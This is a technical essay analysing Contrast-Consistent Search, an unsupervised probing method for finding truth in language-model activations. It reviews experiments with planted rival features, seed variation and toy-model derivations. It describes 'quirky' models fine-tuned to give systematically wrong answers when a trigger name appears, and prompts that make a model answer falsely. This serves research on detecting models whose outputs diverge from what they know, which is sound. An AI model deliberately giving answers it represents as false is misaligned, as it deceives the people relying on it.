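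That does not follow, as an example with two features shows. Suppose each feature matches the truth on 90 per cent of questions and their errors are independent. They disagree on 18 per cent of questions, so they are different labellings. Yet the difference between the means of the true and false texts points equally along both features. Removing it leaves only the first feature minus the second, which has the same distribution for true and false texts, so no probe on what remains can do better than chance. One commenter said the result may reflect linear algebra more than anything about language models.

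Redundancy lets more directions produce the same labelling, but it helps CCS find truth only by making truth more prominent. Suppose truth has the value +1 or −1 on each of 20 coordinates. Rotating the axes turns this into a single coordinate with the values ±√20, about ±4.5, and 19 coordinates that contain no truth. Plain gradient descent, started in a random direction, behaves the same way under both descriptions. Twenty copies therefore help exactly as much as one copy that is √20 times as large, and a rival with values of ±5 on one coordinate would still be more prominent.

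AdamW is an exception, because its first step changes every weight by the same amount, apart from the sign. The feature on 20 coordinates can then change the probe's score 4.5 times as fast as the equivalent feature on one coordinate. This favours truth only if rival features occupy fewer coordinates, and Roger's experiments provide no evidence that they do.

### How prominent truth has to be

Truth can be easy to find without accounting for most of the variation in the activations. Suppose the difference vectors have 4,096 coordinates, each with random noise of standard deviation 1, and truth adds ±10 along one direction. Truth then accounts for only 2.4 per cent of the variation, but a classifier that uses the difference vector of one pair as its direction would be right on about 94 per cent of new questions, because the noise in different pairs is unrelated and largely cancels.

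If we add a rival contrastive feature, unrelated to truth, along a second direction at right angles to the first, the same classifier's accuracy depends on the size of that feature.

| Size of truth | Size of rival | Accuracy on truth |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 | None | 94% |
| ±10 | ±5 | 92% |
| ±10 | ±10 | 75% |
| ±10 | ±20 | 50% |

This calculation covers only the simplest possible classifier and leaves out a CCS probe's random starting weights. But it shows that the view depends on truth having no larger rival. A single one is enough to hide truth completely, while even a lot of evenly spread noise does little harm.

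The view therefore requires truth to be larger than any rival contrastive feature, in the layer and on the questions where CCS is applied. Roger's work on GPT-J suggests that this condition can easily fail. When he added a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS on the last layer became much less accurate. Supervised probes on the same activations did not, so the information about truth was still there. CCS did better eight layers earlier, possibly because the last layer mostly holds information for predicting the next word.

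In 2022, CCS reached about 62 per cent accuracy on RoBERTa and GPT-J, where supervised probes reached nearly 80, so CCS often failed to find truth even when it was readable. Farquhar and colleagues later made CCS miss truth by adding a competing feature to the prompt. Truth does seem to have been larger than competing features on easy questions put to UnifiedQA. Burns and Roger could check this only because they had the answers, which a user of CCS would not have.

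## The view that training finds the most prominent feature

A user of CCS cannot check whether truth is the largest feature that training could find, so it matters what training finds when another feature is larger. Farquhar and colleagues argue that CCS then finds whichever feature is most prominent. On this view, CCS did well in 2022 because truth happened to be prominent in the datasets and prompts that Burns and colleagues used.

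The claim can easily become circular. At one point Farquhar and colleagues explain "most prominent" as "favoured by inductive biases", and by that definition any feature that training finds counts as the most prominent. The claim becomes testable if prominence means a feature's share of the variation in the activations. The top-component method, which uses only the direction of greatest variation, gives a rough measure of prominence in this sense. If the view is right, CCS should give much the same answers as the top-component method, even when those answers are wrong.

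### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a made-up character's opinion to film reviews. Their prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. They followed each review with "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. They then asked for the reader's own view and ended one member of the pair with "I think it is positive" and the other with "I think it is negative".

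Alice's opinion is random, so a probe that follows it will correctly predict her opinion on every review but the review's real sentiment on only about half of them. A probe that tracks the sentiment will show the opposite pattern.

The experiment used three models: Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B (11 billion), and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. On Chinchilla, CCS predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment. So did the top-component method and k-means, which sorts the difference vectors into two clusters. Unlike in the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed", the 50 seeds did not split into two groups, so a user who kept the run with the lowest loss would very probably have kept one that predicted Alice's opinion. Results were the same at other layers of Chinchilla and similar for T5-11B and for two other datasets.

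The model represented both the sentiment of the reviews and Alice's opinion, and CCS found Alice's opinion, which was the larger feature. Farquhar and colleagues plot the activations along the first three principal components. The most visible split is between Alice's two opinions, and within each group the reviews separate by sentiment. This plot is better evidence that the model represented sentiment than the supervised probe's accuracy, which they report on the probe's own training questions, where a linear probe may fit almost any labels.

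It is less clear what the larger feature was. The probe must read a contrastive feature, which here is whether the final word matches Alice's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the probe may simply detect whether the two words are the same. The prompt also says that everyone copies Alice, so a language model should predict that the final word will match hers, and the probe may be reading that prediction. None of these interpretations supports the claim that CCS finds truth, but the experiment is only weak evidence that CCS finds a model's representation of another person's beliefs.

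A second test varied how often the prompt stated Alice's opinion, from zero to seven times. One mention was enough for the probes to track her opinion on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed more. The main results for that model use five mentions, and even then its CCS probes varied more between seeds. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the instruction training made the model more robust.

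I find the repetition test more persuasive than the main experiment, because the reviews and their correct answers stay the same while the rival grows. One would expect the top-component method to switch suddenly from truth to the rival. Suppose truth adds ±10 along one direction, an unrelated rival adds ±9.9 at right angles to it, and the noise is equal in all directions. With enough data, the first principal component lies along truth. If the rival grows to ±10.1, the component lies along the rival instead, and accuracy on truth falls to 50 per cent.

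### What the contrast pairs contribute

Truth would rarely be the largest feature in a model's raw activations, which also reflect the topic, length and style of the text. In May 2023 the researcher Scott Emmons argued that the contrast pairs, not the consistency loss, account for most of CCS's success. The two members of a pair share nearly all their text, so subtracting the activations of one from those of the other cancels most of what is unrelated to truth.

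The effect can be large. Suppose features shared by both members of a pair account for 98 per cent of the variation in the activations, truth for 1 per cent and noise that differs between the members for 1 per cent. Taking the difference within each pair removes the shared features, quadruples the variation due to truth (because +1 and −1 differ by 2) and only doubles the noise, so truth accounts for two thirds of the remaining variation.

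Emmons supported his argument with the 2022 results, in which two methods without a consistency loss reached 97 to 98 per cent of the accuracy of CCS. One was the top-component method, and the other looks for a direction along which the differences form two separate clusters. Both ratios are nearer 98.5 per cent when calculated from the averages in Burns and colleagues' paper. Guessing scores 50 per cent, and the top-component method still achieves about 95 per cent of CCS's improvement over guessing.

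However, on T0, which the average leaves out, CCS beat the top-component method by 12 points, and the cluster search did slightly better than CCS. The direction of greatest variation predicted truth poorly on that model, so CCS does not always depend on variation alone.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS and the top-component method question by question. In every case they examined, the two agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. For example, two methods that are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent errors agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of questions.

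Agreement above that level is weaker evidence than it looks, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both methods always get the same easy 60 per cent of questions right and guess independently on the rest. Each is then right on 80 per cent of questions, and they agree on 80 per cent, even though all they share is success on the easy questions. The Alice experiment is stronger evidence, because both methods did poorly at sentiment and followed the same rival feature, which shared success on easy questions cannot explain.

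### Instructions that should not matter

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a test without adding a competing feature. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and paired each question with a correct or incorrect answer. The text then asked whether the answer was true and ended with "True" or "False". One version of the prompt contained only this text. A second began with instructions to take each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. A third attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith.

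On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and improved with either set of instructions, especially for the top-component method and k-means. True and false answers did not visibly cluster with the plain prompt, but they separated somewhat more clearly with the instructions. The pattern was weaker in the other models, and T5-11B mostly performed at chance.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method for detecting knowledge should not depend on whether the prompt asks for a literal reading. This is not quite fair to CCS, because Burns and colleagues had already noted that it works only if the model actively evaluates whether its input is true, and a warning about myths might cause the model to do so. With the plain prompt, truth may have been absent from the activations, or present but less prominent. Only the second explanation supports the prominence view. Deciding between them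 would require testing a supervised probe on new questions under each prompt.

There is also evidence that CCS can be fairly insensitive to wording. In the 2022 experiments, the standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. However, Burns and colleagues normally trained each probe on all the prompts for a dataset together, which favours features that persist across wordings.

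### Models trained to answer wrongly

The Alice experiment does not show what the model itself treats as the answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) further trained models to give correct answers when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and competing, systematically wrong answers when "Bob" appeared. In addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets.

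In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Alice's easiest questions and applied it to Bob's hardest ones. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On average, a probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The table shows how much of the gap between those two figures each method recovered.

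| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions, Alice's and Bob's |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Top-component method | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | 0.75 | Not tested |

The second column reflects how a user would run CCS, since a method that needs no labels can train on every question. But adding Bob's contexts and the harder questions made both unsupervised methods much worse, even though Mallen and colleagues ran CCS ten times for each probe and kept the run with the lowest loss.

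A low score could mean that a probe followed Bob or that it found nothing useful. Some results for single datasets help distinguish the two. In subtraction, the floor was 0.37, because Bob accepts wrong results, and the ceiling was 0.90. CCS trained on all questions recovered 0.10 of the gap between them, for an AUROC of about 0.42. Probes that ignored both truth and Bob's rule should average about 0.5, so some of them had probably followed Bob. In squaring, the same calculation gives about 0.65, so the probes leaned towards truth there.

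The first column is more favourable to CCS. In Alice's contexts, the truth and the answer the model will give are the same, so a probe trained there could track either. When Mallen and colleagues tested the probes in Bob's contexts, the CCS and top-component probes rarely switched to Bob's answers. Supervised probes were less predictable, particularly in later layers. The unsupervised methods therefore seem to favour a representation of truth that does not depend on who is speaking. The consistency loss is probably not the source of this tendency, since the top-component method shares it.

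Varied wording was also a serious rival. On one model, Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues compared a single prompt template with a mixture of at least ten, and with a mixture in which every text ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct. The figures are again the share of the gap recovered by probes trained on Alice's easy questions.

| Probe | One template | Mixed templates | Mixed templates with the same closing question |
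|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| Top-component method | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

With mixed templates, both unsupervised methods collapsed, but the supervised probe worked almost as well as before, so truth was still readable. This is some of the clearest evidence for the prominence view, because no one had planted an opinion in the text. But it comes from only one model, and centring each template separately, as Burns and colleagues did, might have prevented some of the decline.

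### Rivals that nobody planted

Alice's random opinions arguably make the experiment artificial, since real datasets seldom attach such an opinion to every question, but they also make the probe's failure visible. If Alice had been right about 90 per cent of the reviews, a probe that followed her would have scored 90 per cent on sentiment and looked like a success. In real data, a probe that follows something other than truth, such as human opinion, can go unnoticed in the same way.

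Searches for natural rivals have had mixed results. The team that ran the Alice experiment also wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but could not show that CCS found those beliefs. The probes were inconsistent and inaccurate, and the team could not rule out a bug or a model too weak to detect the pattern.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* comes closer to a positive result. It tested CCS, the top-component method and several other techniques on Llama 3.1 8B, using political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched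 toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

These datasets are more natural, but they do not isolate prominence as cleanly. A model of that size may lack the information needed to tell whether an obscure political claim is true. Methods that rely on the model's own outputs produced the same error, so the way CCS selects a probe can't be the only cause.

The same study also used mathematics problems with two proposed solutions, adding a feature to one solution at random. A character's agreement with a solution lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* attributes the difference to prominence, but it infers each feature's prominence from the drop in accuracy, so this argument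 is circular too.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tests this view more directly by removing the competing feature. It sorts the pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If each cluster corresponds to one of Alice's two opinions, the final word matches her opinion in either all or none of the cluster's "positive" texts, and likewise for its "negative" texts. Centring therefore removes this feature but keeps the sentiment, which still varies. Probes trained after this step did better, as expected if a larger feature had been obscuring the truth. But the study also found that competing features affected standard CCS less than Farquhar and colleagues had suggested.

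Truth can also become less prominent without any new competing feature. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail when one answer is correct much more often than the other. This happens because centring reduces the variation in truth when the dataset is unbalanced. If a fraction q of the questions have the answer "Yes", truth keeps 4q(1 − q) of the variation it would have in a balanced dataset, which is 36 per cent when q is 0.9 and 4 per cent when q is 0.99. Training could then find a feature that would be too small to matter in a balanced dataset.

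If the training answers are all correct or all incorrect, variation along the truth direction should disappear. On Llama 3.1 8B, CCS and the top-component method did much worse after training only on correct solutions to mathematics problems, as expected, but they did as well as usual, or better, after training only on incorrect ones. Perhaps the model represented some incorrect solutions as more wrong than others, which would leave some of that variation.

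### Whether models make truth prominent

A defender of CCS can accept that training follows prominence and still expect it to find truth. A model is likely to represent strongly whatever it uses, and Burns argued that truth is useful for predicting text. But a model most directly uses its prediction of the next word, which is not always true. When Burns and colleagues placed wrong answers before each question, CCS remained accurate on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the text, but its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent on those from the decoder, which produces the answer. The argument is therefore stronger for activations further from the output, where Mallen and colleagues also found that probes transferred best.

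A model can represent a feature without an unsupervised search finding it. Wen and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), asked Llama 70B to judge which of two poems was better, where the "right" answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun. Their method, which searches for labels that are consistent and predictable from one another, did no better than guessing. The model could surely detect the word "sun", but nothing in the task made that the relevant distinction. The method differs from CCS and the task was deliberately impossible, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

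Training a model to answer questions might make truth more prominent, and T5-FLAN-XXL's resistance to Alice's opinion hints that it does. There is little other evidence. Chinchilla dates from 2022, the quirky models are based on Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral, and the 2026 tests used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, without training to follow instructions. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Alice experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Newer assistants have had far more training on questions than T5-FLAN-XXL, but some of that training rewards agreement with the user, which could also make an opinion in the prompt more prominent.

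## The view that the starting weights decide

CCS probes trained on the same activations often give different answers when researchers change only the random starting weights. Some track truth, some track another feature and some track nothing that anyone has identified. If training always found the most prominent feature, every run would give the same answers, apart from swapping true and false.

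### Runs that differ only in their starting weights

The 50 seeds in each experiment by Farquhar and colleagues differed only in their starting weights. In the experiment that appended "Banana" or "Shed" to film reviews, many of the Chinchilla probes predicted the appended word with 100 per cent accuracy. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment was about 50 per cent, so the other probes had not found the truth either. The top-component method and k-means predicted the word reliably.

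The same experiment gave a cleaner split on DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia passages that the model sorts by topic. The correct choice of topic lay along the first principal component and the appended word along the second. The top-component method and k-means did well on the topic, as the prominence view predicts. CCS found the topic in some runs and the word, the less prominent feature, in others.

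In another experiment, the prompt never states Alice's opinion about the passage being tested. It first gives three examples in which Alice names a passage's topic. In the modified version, she answers correctly unless the passage is about a company, when she deliberately answers wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. A fourth passage follows, and the two members of the contrast pair end with Alice saying "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". Half the passages were about companies. On those, almost half of the Chinchilla probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did relatively well on other topics. The top-component method and k-means mostly gave the right topic even for companies.

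The probes that followed Alice may not have failed. The text ends with a claim about what Alice says, and for a company passage that claim is true only if she names the wrong topic, so a probe that tracked the literal truth of the whole text would follow Alice. Either way, the same activations supported two different labellings, and the seed determined which one CCS found.

This result may be fragile. T5-FLAN-XXL gave accurate probes for all topics, and the T5-11B probes seemed mainly to detect whether a passage was about a company. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated the experiment on three other models and found that standard CCS was accurate throughout. It reproduced the effect of random words on Mistral 7B, but all 50 probes on that model followed the appended word, so the starting weights made little difference.

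Accuracy also varies between seeds when nobody has deliberately added a competing feature. Schouten and Bloem trained probes from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They took the activations either at the answer or at the full stop after it. They reported the mean and standard deviation of the accuracies, and separately the lowest, median and highest, all in per cent.

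| Dataset | Answer: mean ± s.d. | Answer: lowest / median / highest | Full stop: mean ± s.d. | Full stop: lowest / median / highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 91 ± 0 | 92 / 92 / 92 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 100 ± 1 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 / 99 / 99 | 99 ± 0 | 98 / 98 / 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 / 94 / 94 | 93 ± 0 | 92 / 93 / 93 |
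| IMDb reviews | 87 ± 0 | 86 / 87 / 88 | 87 ± 7 | 87 / 88 / 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 84 / 86 / 87 | 82 ± 16 | 48 / 93 / 94 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 49 / 86 / 90 | 85 ± 6 | 81 / 85 / 93 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 51 / 55 / 68 | 48 ± 2 | 47 / 47 / 52 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 46 / 50 / 61 | 54 ± 7 | 45 / 57 / 68 |

The two summaries cannot describe the same runs. For EntailmentBank at the answer, the mean score is 79, but the lowest run scored 84. For IMDb at the full stop, a standard deviation of 7 is impossible if every run scored between 87 and 89. The disagreement makes the exact figures unreliable, but both summaries show almost no variation on the easiest datasets and a lot on some of the harder ones.

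Where scores vary widely, the runs seem to fall into groups. For EntailmentBank at the full stop, the median run scored 93 and the lowest 48. If three quarters of the runs scored 93 and a quarter scored 48, the mean would be 82, as in the first summary, and the standard deviation would be 19 or 20, not far from the reported 16. So most runs probably found truth and a minority found something unrelated to it.

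The same pattern appears in a newer model, Google's Gemma 3. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) ran CCS on it 100 times, and only 70 of the probes reached 90 per cent accuracy on held-out factual questions. The questions were easy for the model, whose largest version answered 99 per cent of the general factual questions correctly when they came without context.

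The other 30 probes may have followed a feature other than truth. The study used the training set from its main experiments, which combined plain questions with an "opposite day" prompt that made Gemma answer most questions wrongly. The answer Gemma was about to give would then be a second contrastive feature in the data, alongside truth. This is a guess, because the study dropped the 30 probes from its analysis. Even the 70 successful probes often did worse than chance on factual questions after a long conversation.

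### The first steps of training

The loss itself explains why the starting weights can matter. Let u be a probe's score for the "Yes" text and v its score for the "No" text. When both are close to zero, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4. The consistency loss is then about (u + v)²/16, which is negligible for small scores. The original confidence loss is the square of the smaller probability, or about ¼ plus a quarter of the smaller score. Since the smaller score equals ½(u + v) − ½|u − v|, and centring makes the average of u + v equal to 2b, averaging over all pairs gives

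Original loss ≈ ¼ + b/4 − ⅛ × average of |θ·d|,

where d is the difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻). For scores of 0.1 and −0.1, the formula gives 0.225 and the exact loss is 0.2256.

Apart from lowering the bias b, the quickest way to reduce this loss is to increase the average size of θ·d. Early training therefore moves θ towards directions in which the members of a pair differ a lot, and consistency hardly matters. Each step of gradient descent reverses the sign of every d for which θ·d is negative, averages the resulting vectors, and adds a small multiple of that average to θ. In effect, the probe trains on its own current answers as labels, and the first of those answers come from the random starting weights.

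The symmetric loss has an additional term. With m for the midpoint of a pair, as before, it is approximately

Symmetric loss ≈ ¼ − ⅛ × average of |θ·d| − ¼ × average of |θ·m + b|.

Because of the last term, putting weight on a shared feature also reduces the loss at first. Suppose long reviews give both members of a pair a score of 0.1 and short reviews give both a score of −0.1. The symmetric loss is about 0.228, lower than the 0.25 for a probe that always outputs one half. The original loss averages 0.253, because it rises more on long reviews than it falls on short ones. The correction that removed the preference for low probabilities therefore introduced an early pull towards features that cannot satisfy the consistency loss. This pull fades as the scores grow, because the consistency loss increases with the square of u + v. It stops when both probabilities are near 0.4 or 0.6, the values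 that the best constant probe outputs.

These formulas hold only for small scores, and the published runs start with larger ones. With the scaling and starting weights that Farquhar and colleagues used, a typical starting score is about 1 in size, and the setup Burns and colleagues used appears to give similar scores. For scores of 1 and −1, the formula gives a loss of 0, but the exact loss is 0.072. The probe still trains on its own answers, but a calculation of which feature it will track should not assume small weights.

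### A model with two features

A small model can be solved exactly without any such assumption. Suppose the activations have two coordinates. For each question, t is +1 or −1 according to the correct answer, and r is +1 or −1 according to an unrelated rival feature, such as a random opinion. The "Yes" text has activations (At, Br) and the "No" text has (−At, −Br), so both features are contrastive. A is the size of the truth feature and B is the size of the rival. The probe has weights θ₁ and θ₂ and no bias. It is trained on the symmetric loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

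The two scores in each pair are opposite, so the consistency loss is always zero. Write T = A|θ₁| for what truth contributes to the size of the score and R = B|θ₂| for what the rival contributes. On half the questions the two contributions add up, and the score has size T + R. On the other half they conflict, and it has size |T − R|. The loss is

½σ(−(T + R))² + ½σ(−|T − R|)².

Let h(z) = 2σ(z)σ(−z)² be the rate at which σ(−z)² falls as z grows. It is 0.25 at z = 0 and decreases steadily from there, so the loss is steepest for questions on which the probe is unsure. If T is larger than R, the contributions change at these rates:

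T changes at ½A² × [h(T − R) + h(T + R)]

R changes at −½B² × [h(T − R) − h(T + R)]

The first rate is always positive. The second is negative because h(T − R) exceeds h(T + R). So T grows without limit, while R shrinks towards zero. This happens because the probe is least confident on questions where the features conflict, and it can become more confident there only by relying more on truth and less on the rival. If R is larger at the start, the same argument applies with the roles reversed. The probe therefore ends up tracking truth if and only if A|θ₁| is larger than B|θ₂| at the start. Either way, the loss goes to zero, though more slowly for the smaller feature.

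For example, suppose truth has size 2 and the rival has size 1. Starting weights of 0.3 and 0.5 give contributions of 0.6 and 0.5. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.333 and 0.493, and the probe eventually tracks truth. If the starting weights are 0.2 and 0.5 instead, the contributions are 0.4 and 0.5, and the probe tracks the rival even though truth is twice as large.

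In this model, whichever contribution is larger at the start determines the sign of every score. Training never changes an answer and only makes it more confident.

A result on a similar problem also depends on the starting point. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) studies a linear classifier that trains on unlabelled data by making its own predictions more confident. It shows that this can increase the classifier's reliance on a misleading feature, because training reinforces existing biases. But if the classifier starts out reasonably accurate, then under further assumptions about the data, training removes its reliance on the misleading feature altogether. That classifier has already learnt from labelled data in another domain, whereas CCS starts from random weights, so nothing makes its starting point accurate.

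### The odds of finding truth

If the starting weights come from the same bell curve, the chance that A|θ₁| is larger than B|θ₂| is

(2/π) × arctan(A/B).

For several ratios, the table gives the chance and the accuracy a researcher would observe over many runs. A run scores 100 per cent if it tracks truth and 50 per cent if it tracks the rival.

| Size of truth to size of rival | Runs that find truth | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
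|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 2 to 1 | 70% | 85% | 23 points |
| 3 to 1 | 80% | 90% | 20 points |
| 10 to 1 | 94% | 97% | 12 points |

The top-component method would find truth every time in all but the first row, because it only needs truth to be slightly larger than the rival. This may explain the results of the experiment with Alice's unstated opinion. Half the passages were about companies, so Alice's answers matched the correct ones on half the questions, as an unrelated rival's would. If 45 per cent of the probes followed her, the formula implies that truth is about 17 per cent larger than the rival. That would be enough for the top-component method to find truth, but CCS would choose between them almost at random.

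The formula does much worse on Schouten and Bloem's easy datasets. For there to be even a 50 per cent chance that all 30 runs find truth, truth would have to be about 28 times as large as its rival. It could be that much larger, or those datasets might contain no rival at all. The model also leaves out things that reduce the influence of the starting weights.

### Noise and overlapping features

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, most of which have little to do with truth or any single rival. Suppose the model also contains 4,096 coordinates of contrastive noise with a standard deviation of 1, while truth has size 10 and the rival size 5. The scores of a random probe of length 1 are then mostly noise, with a standard deviation of about 1. Truth typically contributes only about 0.16 (10/64), and the rival about half that.

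While noise dominates, the scores follow a bell curve, and the loss depends only on their variance. Given enough questions, gradient flow makes each weight grow at a rate proportional to the variance of its coordinate, which is 100 for truth, 25 for the rival and 1 for noise. By the time truth contributes as much as the noise, its typical lead over the rival has grown from a factor of 2 to about 8. The chance of finding truth rises from 70 per cent to roughly 90. If the rival were the larger feature, it would gain in the same way.

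AdamW would probably weaken the influence of the start even more. With 4,096 coordinates a typical starting weight is 1/64, or about 0.016. AdamW's first steps change each weight by about the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.01, two steps add more to a weight than it had at the beginning. While noise dominates, the weights for truth and the rival both grow by these equal steps, and the ratio of their contributions moves towards the ratio of their sizes. (This assumes that each feature has its own coordinate.)

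The model's two features are also unrelated, whereas natural rivals, such as what most people believe, agree with truth on most questions. Suppose truth and the rival agree on 90 per cent of questions and the starting weights are very small. Both contributions then grow at first, because the features agree on so many questions. If truth has the larger contribution, it grows at a rate of A²/4 and the rival at 0.8B²/4. If either feature is more than about 12 per cent larger than the other, it will therefore overtake the other from any sufficiently small start. In the published runs, where scores start near 1, the difference in size would have to be greater.

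Both changes bring the model closer to the prominence view. The starting weights matter most when two features are similar in size, are unrelated to each other, and stand out from the noise. Alice's stated opinion, which nearly all Chinchilla probes followed, was probably far from meeting these conditions.

With three unrelated features of equal size, a probe can settle on a majority vote instead of any single feature, answering "Yes" when at least two of the three indicate "Yes". If one feature's contribution grows slightly larger than the others, the probe's answers become less confident on the questions where that feature is outvoted. Training on those questions then reduces the feature's lead, so the vote is stable, and the probe's loss also goes to zero. The probe reaches this vote whenever no feature's starting contribution is larger than the other two combined, which is true of about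 35 per cent of random starts. The vote agrees with each feature on 75 per cent of questions, and a vote among five equal features agrees with each on 69 per cent.

Probes of this kind would be hard to recognise in an experiment that checks only for truth and one known rival. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* tested standard CCS probes on Mistral 7B, using reviews with Alice's stated opinion added. Most of the probes were near chance on sentiment, but only a few followed Alice. The probes that followed neither may be votes among several features, or they may have found some other single feature.

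### A failing optimiser or several features

Researchers have treated variation between seeds both as a fault in training and as information about the data. Burns and colleagues list "improving its reliability" among the straightforward improvements to CCS, and their practice of keeping the run with the lowest loss makes most sense if the other runs got stuck. Schouten and Bloem first suspected the two-part loss, but later attributed the variation to datasets that don't isolate a single contrastive feature, because CCS was least reliable on the datasets where their own method found several similarly consistent directions.

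Schouten and Bloem's main example is COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. The most consistent direction they found separated bad events from good ones. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the guests going hungry scored high and the guests being gracious scored low. This shows that a natural dataset can contain a strong rival to truth. But COPA doesn't illustrate variation between seeds well, because CCS did poorly on it in most runs. The largest spreads were on EntailmentBank and SNLI, and they do not identify the rivals in those datasets.

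The choice of dataset cannot be the whole explanation either. With the same SNLI questions, the standard deviation is 14 points when the probe reads the answer and 6 when it reads the full stop. For IMDb, it is 0 at the answer and 7 at the full stop. The standard deviation must depend on the mix of features that the model represents at a particular token, which a researcher cannot judge by reading the questions.

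In the two-feature model, the two explanations are compatible. The optimiser lowers the loss at every moment, but the loss has two separate valleys, and the starting weights determine which one the probe enters. With only one contrastive feature, the starting weights would determine only which class the probe labels true. Any other variation therefore requires both a loss with several valleys and data with several features.

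Real runs could also vary because a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of a small training set, a possibility the model leaves out. Some seeds may therefore end at labellings that depend on peculiarities of the training questions.

The losses of individual runs would help separate these causes. A probe that got stuck should have a high loss even on its training questions. One that merely fitted those questions should have a high loss only on new ones, and one that found a lasting rival to truth should have a low loss on both. Schouten and Bloem report accuracies for their 30 seeds but not losses. Burns and colleagues say their learning rate was good for "consistently achieving low unsupervised loss", which counts against many of their runs having got stuck. They do not say how closely the answers from their ten runs agreed.

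## Whether the loss rewards variance or relative consistency

On the prominence view, CCS is a roundabout way of doing what the top-component method does directly. Some simple algebra about the variance of the pair differences appears to support this. Let X be the score that a direction gives to the "Yes" text of a pair and Y its score for the "No" text. Centring makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

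Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY],

where E is the average over all pairs. Scott Emmons, in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (2023), credits this decomposition to the researcher Nora Belrose. He compares the first two terms to the confidence loss, because they are large when scores are far from zero, and the last to the consistency loss, because it is positive when the two scores tend to have opposite signs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* uses the same identity to argue that CCS favours contrastive features with high variance.

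The identity shows that the top-component method rewards consistency to some extent, but not that CCS balances variance and consistency in the same way. A direction with large scores can be the top component even if X and Y are unrelated. A CCS probe on that direction would put both members of about half the pairs on the same side of its boundary and have a high loss.

Emmons also suggested that CCS's slightly higher accuracy might come from its bias b, which the top-component method lacks. The bias cancels out of the probe's answers, but it could still affect which direction training finds.

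### Training on half the loss

Schouten and Bloem trained probes on each part of the loss separately. On IMDb film reviews, full CCS reached 87 per cent accuracy. The confidence loss alone gave 81 per cent, with a standard deviation of 9 points between runs, and the consistency loss alone gave 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Ruling out the trivial solutions with zero or orthogonal weights did not restore accuracy.

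Centring partly replaces the consistency loss, so the confidence loss can work without it. The useless solution to the confidence loss is to output 0 for every text, which requires a negative score for every text. Schouten and Bloem's probe cannot reach that solution because it has no bias and the centred scores average zero. The easiest way for it to give one text in every pair a low score is to give the other text a high score.

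The consistency loss can favour an uninformative direction over the truth direction, even when the uninformative one is not a trivial solution. Suppose the truth direction gives the two members of a pair scores of 1 and −1, each with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The noise produces a consistency loss of about 0.0008. Now suppose another direction contains no information and gives every text a score of +0.01 or −0.01 at random. Its consistency loss is about 0.00001, some 60 times lower, only because its scores hardly vary.

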